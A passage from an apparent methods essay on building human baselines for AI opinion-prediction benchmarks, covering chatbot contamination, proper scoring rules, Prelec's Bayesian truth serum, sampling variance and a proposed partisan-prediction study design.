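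Chatbots are a newer problem for human baselines. In a second experiment by Lippert and colleagues, participants from a university subject pool forecast more accurately when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4. If online workers secretly consulted one, the human baseline would partly measure the chatbot's accuracy. A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce, so at least some participants should work under supervision.

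### Rewarding honest estimates

Paying for accuracy has had small or inconsistent effects on partisans' guesses, but it still shows people what the researchers want. The payment rule also affects which answer is best for someone who is unsure.

Suppose a worker thinks there is a 70% chance that 80% of Republicans agree with a statement and a 30% chance that only 20% do. If the payment falls with the squared error, the worker should report the average of these possibilities, $0.7\times 80+0.3\times 20=62\%$. For a true share $p$ and an answer $q$, the expected squared error is

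$$E[(p-q)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(p)+(E[p]-q)^2,$$

and only the last term depends on the answer. It is zero when $q$ equals the worker's average expectation.

If the payment falls with the absolute error, the worker should report the median instead, which is 80%. That answer has an expected error of 18 points, compared with 25 for 62%. Ahler and Sood's bonus for guesses within five points of the truth would also favor answers near 80%.

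These workers are honestly giving different summaries of the same belief, so the payment should use the same measure as the published score. If that score is total variation distance, workers should be paid by absolute error. The forecasters in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* knew that the researchers would judge them by squared error, so they at least knew what to aim for. Paying only the most accurate person would be worse than paying by either absolute or squared error, because it encourages extreme guesses that occasionally win.

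Researchers can even pay people before the survey is complete. They pick one member of the group at random and charge a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if that member agrees with the statement and $q^2$ if not. If the true share is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2.$$

The penalty has derivative $2(q-p)$ with respect to $q$, so it is lowest when $q=p$. Economists use the term "proper scoring rule" for a rule that rewards people for reporting exactly what they believe.

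### What people's own answers can add

The economist Drazen Prelec found a way to reward honesty even about opinions, which researchers can't check. His method, the Bayesian truth serum (2004), asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Let $x_k$ be the share who choose answer $k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share. Someone who chooses $k$ and predicts the shares $y_1,\dots,y_n$ scores

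$$\log\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j x_j\log\frac{y_j}{x_j}.$$

The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% choose an answer and the typical prediction was 20%, the term is $\log(0.30/0.20)\approx 0.41$. This favors honesty because people who reason as Dawes described expect their own view to be more common than the crowd predicts. Prelec proved that if the crowd is large and people start from the same background beliefs, answering honestly is each person's best strategy when everyone else does the same.

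The second term rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum, zero, when the predicted shares are exactly right. It is the negative KL divergence, so researchers would have to set a minimum prediction, such as 1%, to avoid infinite penalties.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same two questions to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. For example, many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. The method selects "no" because it is more common than people predict, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

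An answer to an opinion question isn't correct just because it is surprisingly popular. For example, far more people are willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change than others guess, which shows a large perception gap but not that they are right to be willing.

The method could still help a crowd estimate another group's views if researchers turn the estimate into a factual question, such as "Do most Republicans think properly controlled immigration can be good for America?" Suppose 40% of Democrats say yes, but Democrats predict on average that only 25% of their group will. The method would choose yes, which is correct, while a majority vote would choose no. Unlike averaging, the method can correct a shared error when a minority knows the truth and knows that others don't. It is unclear whether enough Democrats have that knowledge about Republicans' views.

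### How many people

A human baseline is uncertain because a different set of questions or people might have produced a different score. Meister and colleagues calculated the margin of error for the human score by resampling only the questions, which leaves out part of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of people.

Suppose $J$ people each answer $m$ of $Q$ questions, and each question gets the same number of answers. Let errors vary between questions with standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and between people with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and let $\sigma_e$ be the remaining variation. The variance of the average error is then

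$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Jm}.$$

Resampling only the questions replaces the middle term with approximately $\sigma_p^2/(Jm)$, as if every answer had come from a different person. Even if each person answered only four questions, this would leave out three-quarters of the uncertainty due to differences between people.

Suppose 20 people answer all 100 questions, with $\sigma_q=0.08$, $\sigma_p=0.06$ and $\sigma_e=0.12$. These values are invented but plausible for average errors around 0.3. The correct 95% margin is about ±0.031, while resampling only the questions gives ±0.017. Adding more questions would barely reduce the part of the margin that comes from having only 20 people.

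*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to justify their sample size, state the smallest difference they could detect, and say which results depend on one another. Meister and colleagues don't explain why they collected four estimates per question. Four may be enough for an average over many questions, but it is too few to show how a large crowd would do on a single question.

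### A stronger baseline

A good test could use 60 questions from a new national poll, with Democrats and Republicans as the groups to predict. The questions should include some on which the parties agree, because a set chosen for disagreement can't show whether people and models predict differences that don't exist. The pollster would hold back the results until all the predictions had been collected.

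| | Number of people | Predictions each | Predictions per question and party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll respondents | 1,000 Democrats, 1,000 Republicans | None | None |
| Lay predictors | 120 Democrats, 120 Republicans | 20 | 40 |
| Pollsters and other survey specialists | 48 | 20 | 8 |

With 1,000 respondents per party, the noise floor is about 0.02 on a four-option question. The predictors would be different people from the respondents. Similarly, *When Synthetic Users Fail* tests models on a small sample of profiles but calculates each group's real distribution from the full survey, so the small sample doesn't make the reference noisier.

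The lay predictors would come from a panel that resembles the adult population in age, sex and education. Each would estimate their own party's answers to ten questions and the other party's answers to ten different questions. Half would give their own answers before making the estimates, and half would give them afterwards. Independently of that split, half would see five earlier poll results for the party they were estimating, and the rest would see only its name. The models would make estimates both with and without the poll results, using the same instructions as the lay predictors and no web access. At least 40 of the lay predictors would work under supervision, to check whether the others were using chatbots.

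Everyone would enter a percentage for each option, with a running total on the screen. Besides an hourly wage, each person would get a bonus of $10 minus 10 cents for every 0.01 of total variation distance on one randomly chosen prediction, so an error of 0.20 would leave a bonus of $8. If the task takes half an hour at $12 an hour and the average error is 0.25, the lay predictors would cost about $3,240 before recruitment fees.

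With the invented values above, the average error of the 120 lay people who see only the party's name would have a margin of about ±0.012 on these 60 questions. The margin for the 48 specialists, who would also see only the name, would be ±0.019. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.024 between the two question orders. It could detect a much smaller difference, about 0.01, between people's predictions for their own party and for the other party, because the same people make both. To generalize to other questions, researchers would have to resample the questions as well as the people, which would widen the margins.

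For each question and party, 20 lay people (ten party members and ten outsiders) would make predictions from the party's name alone. Researchers would report the average error of a single person, the error of random crowds of five and the error of all 20 pooled. For the specialists, they would report only the first two. One model answer would be compared with the single person, and the average of several companies' models with the crowds. The uniform guess and the noise floor would appear beside these scores. Before seeing any results, the researchers would register which comparison is the main one, so that they couldn't later choose whichever crowd size the model beats.
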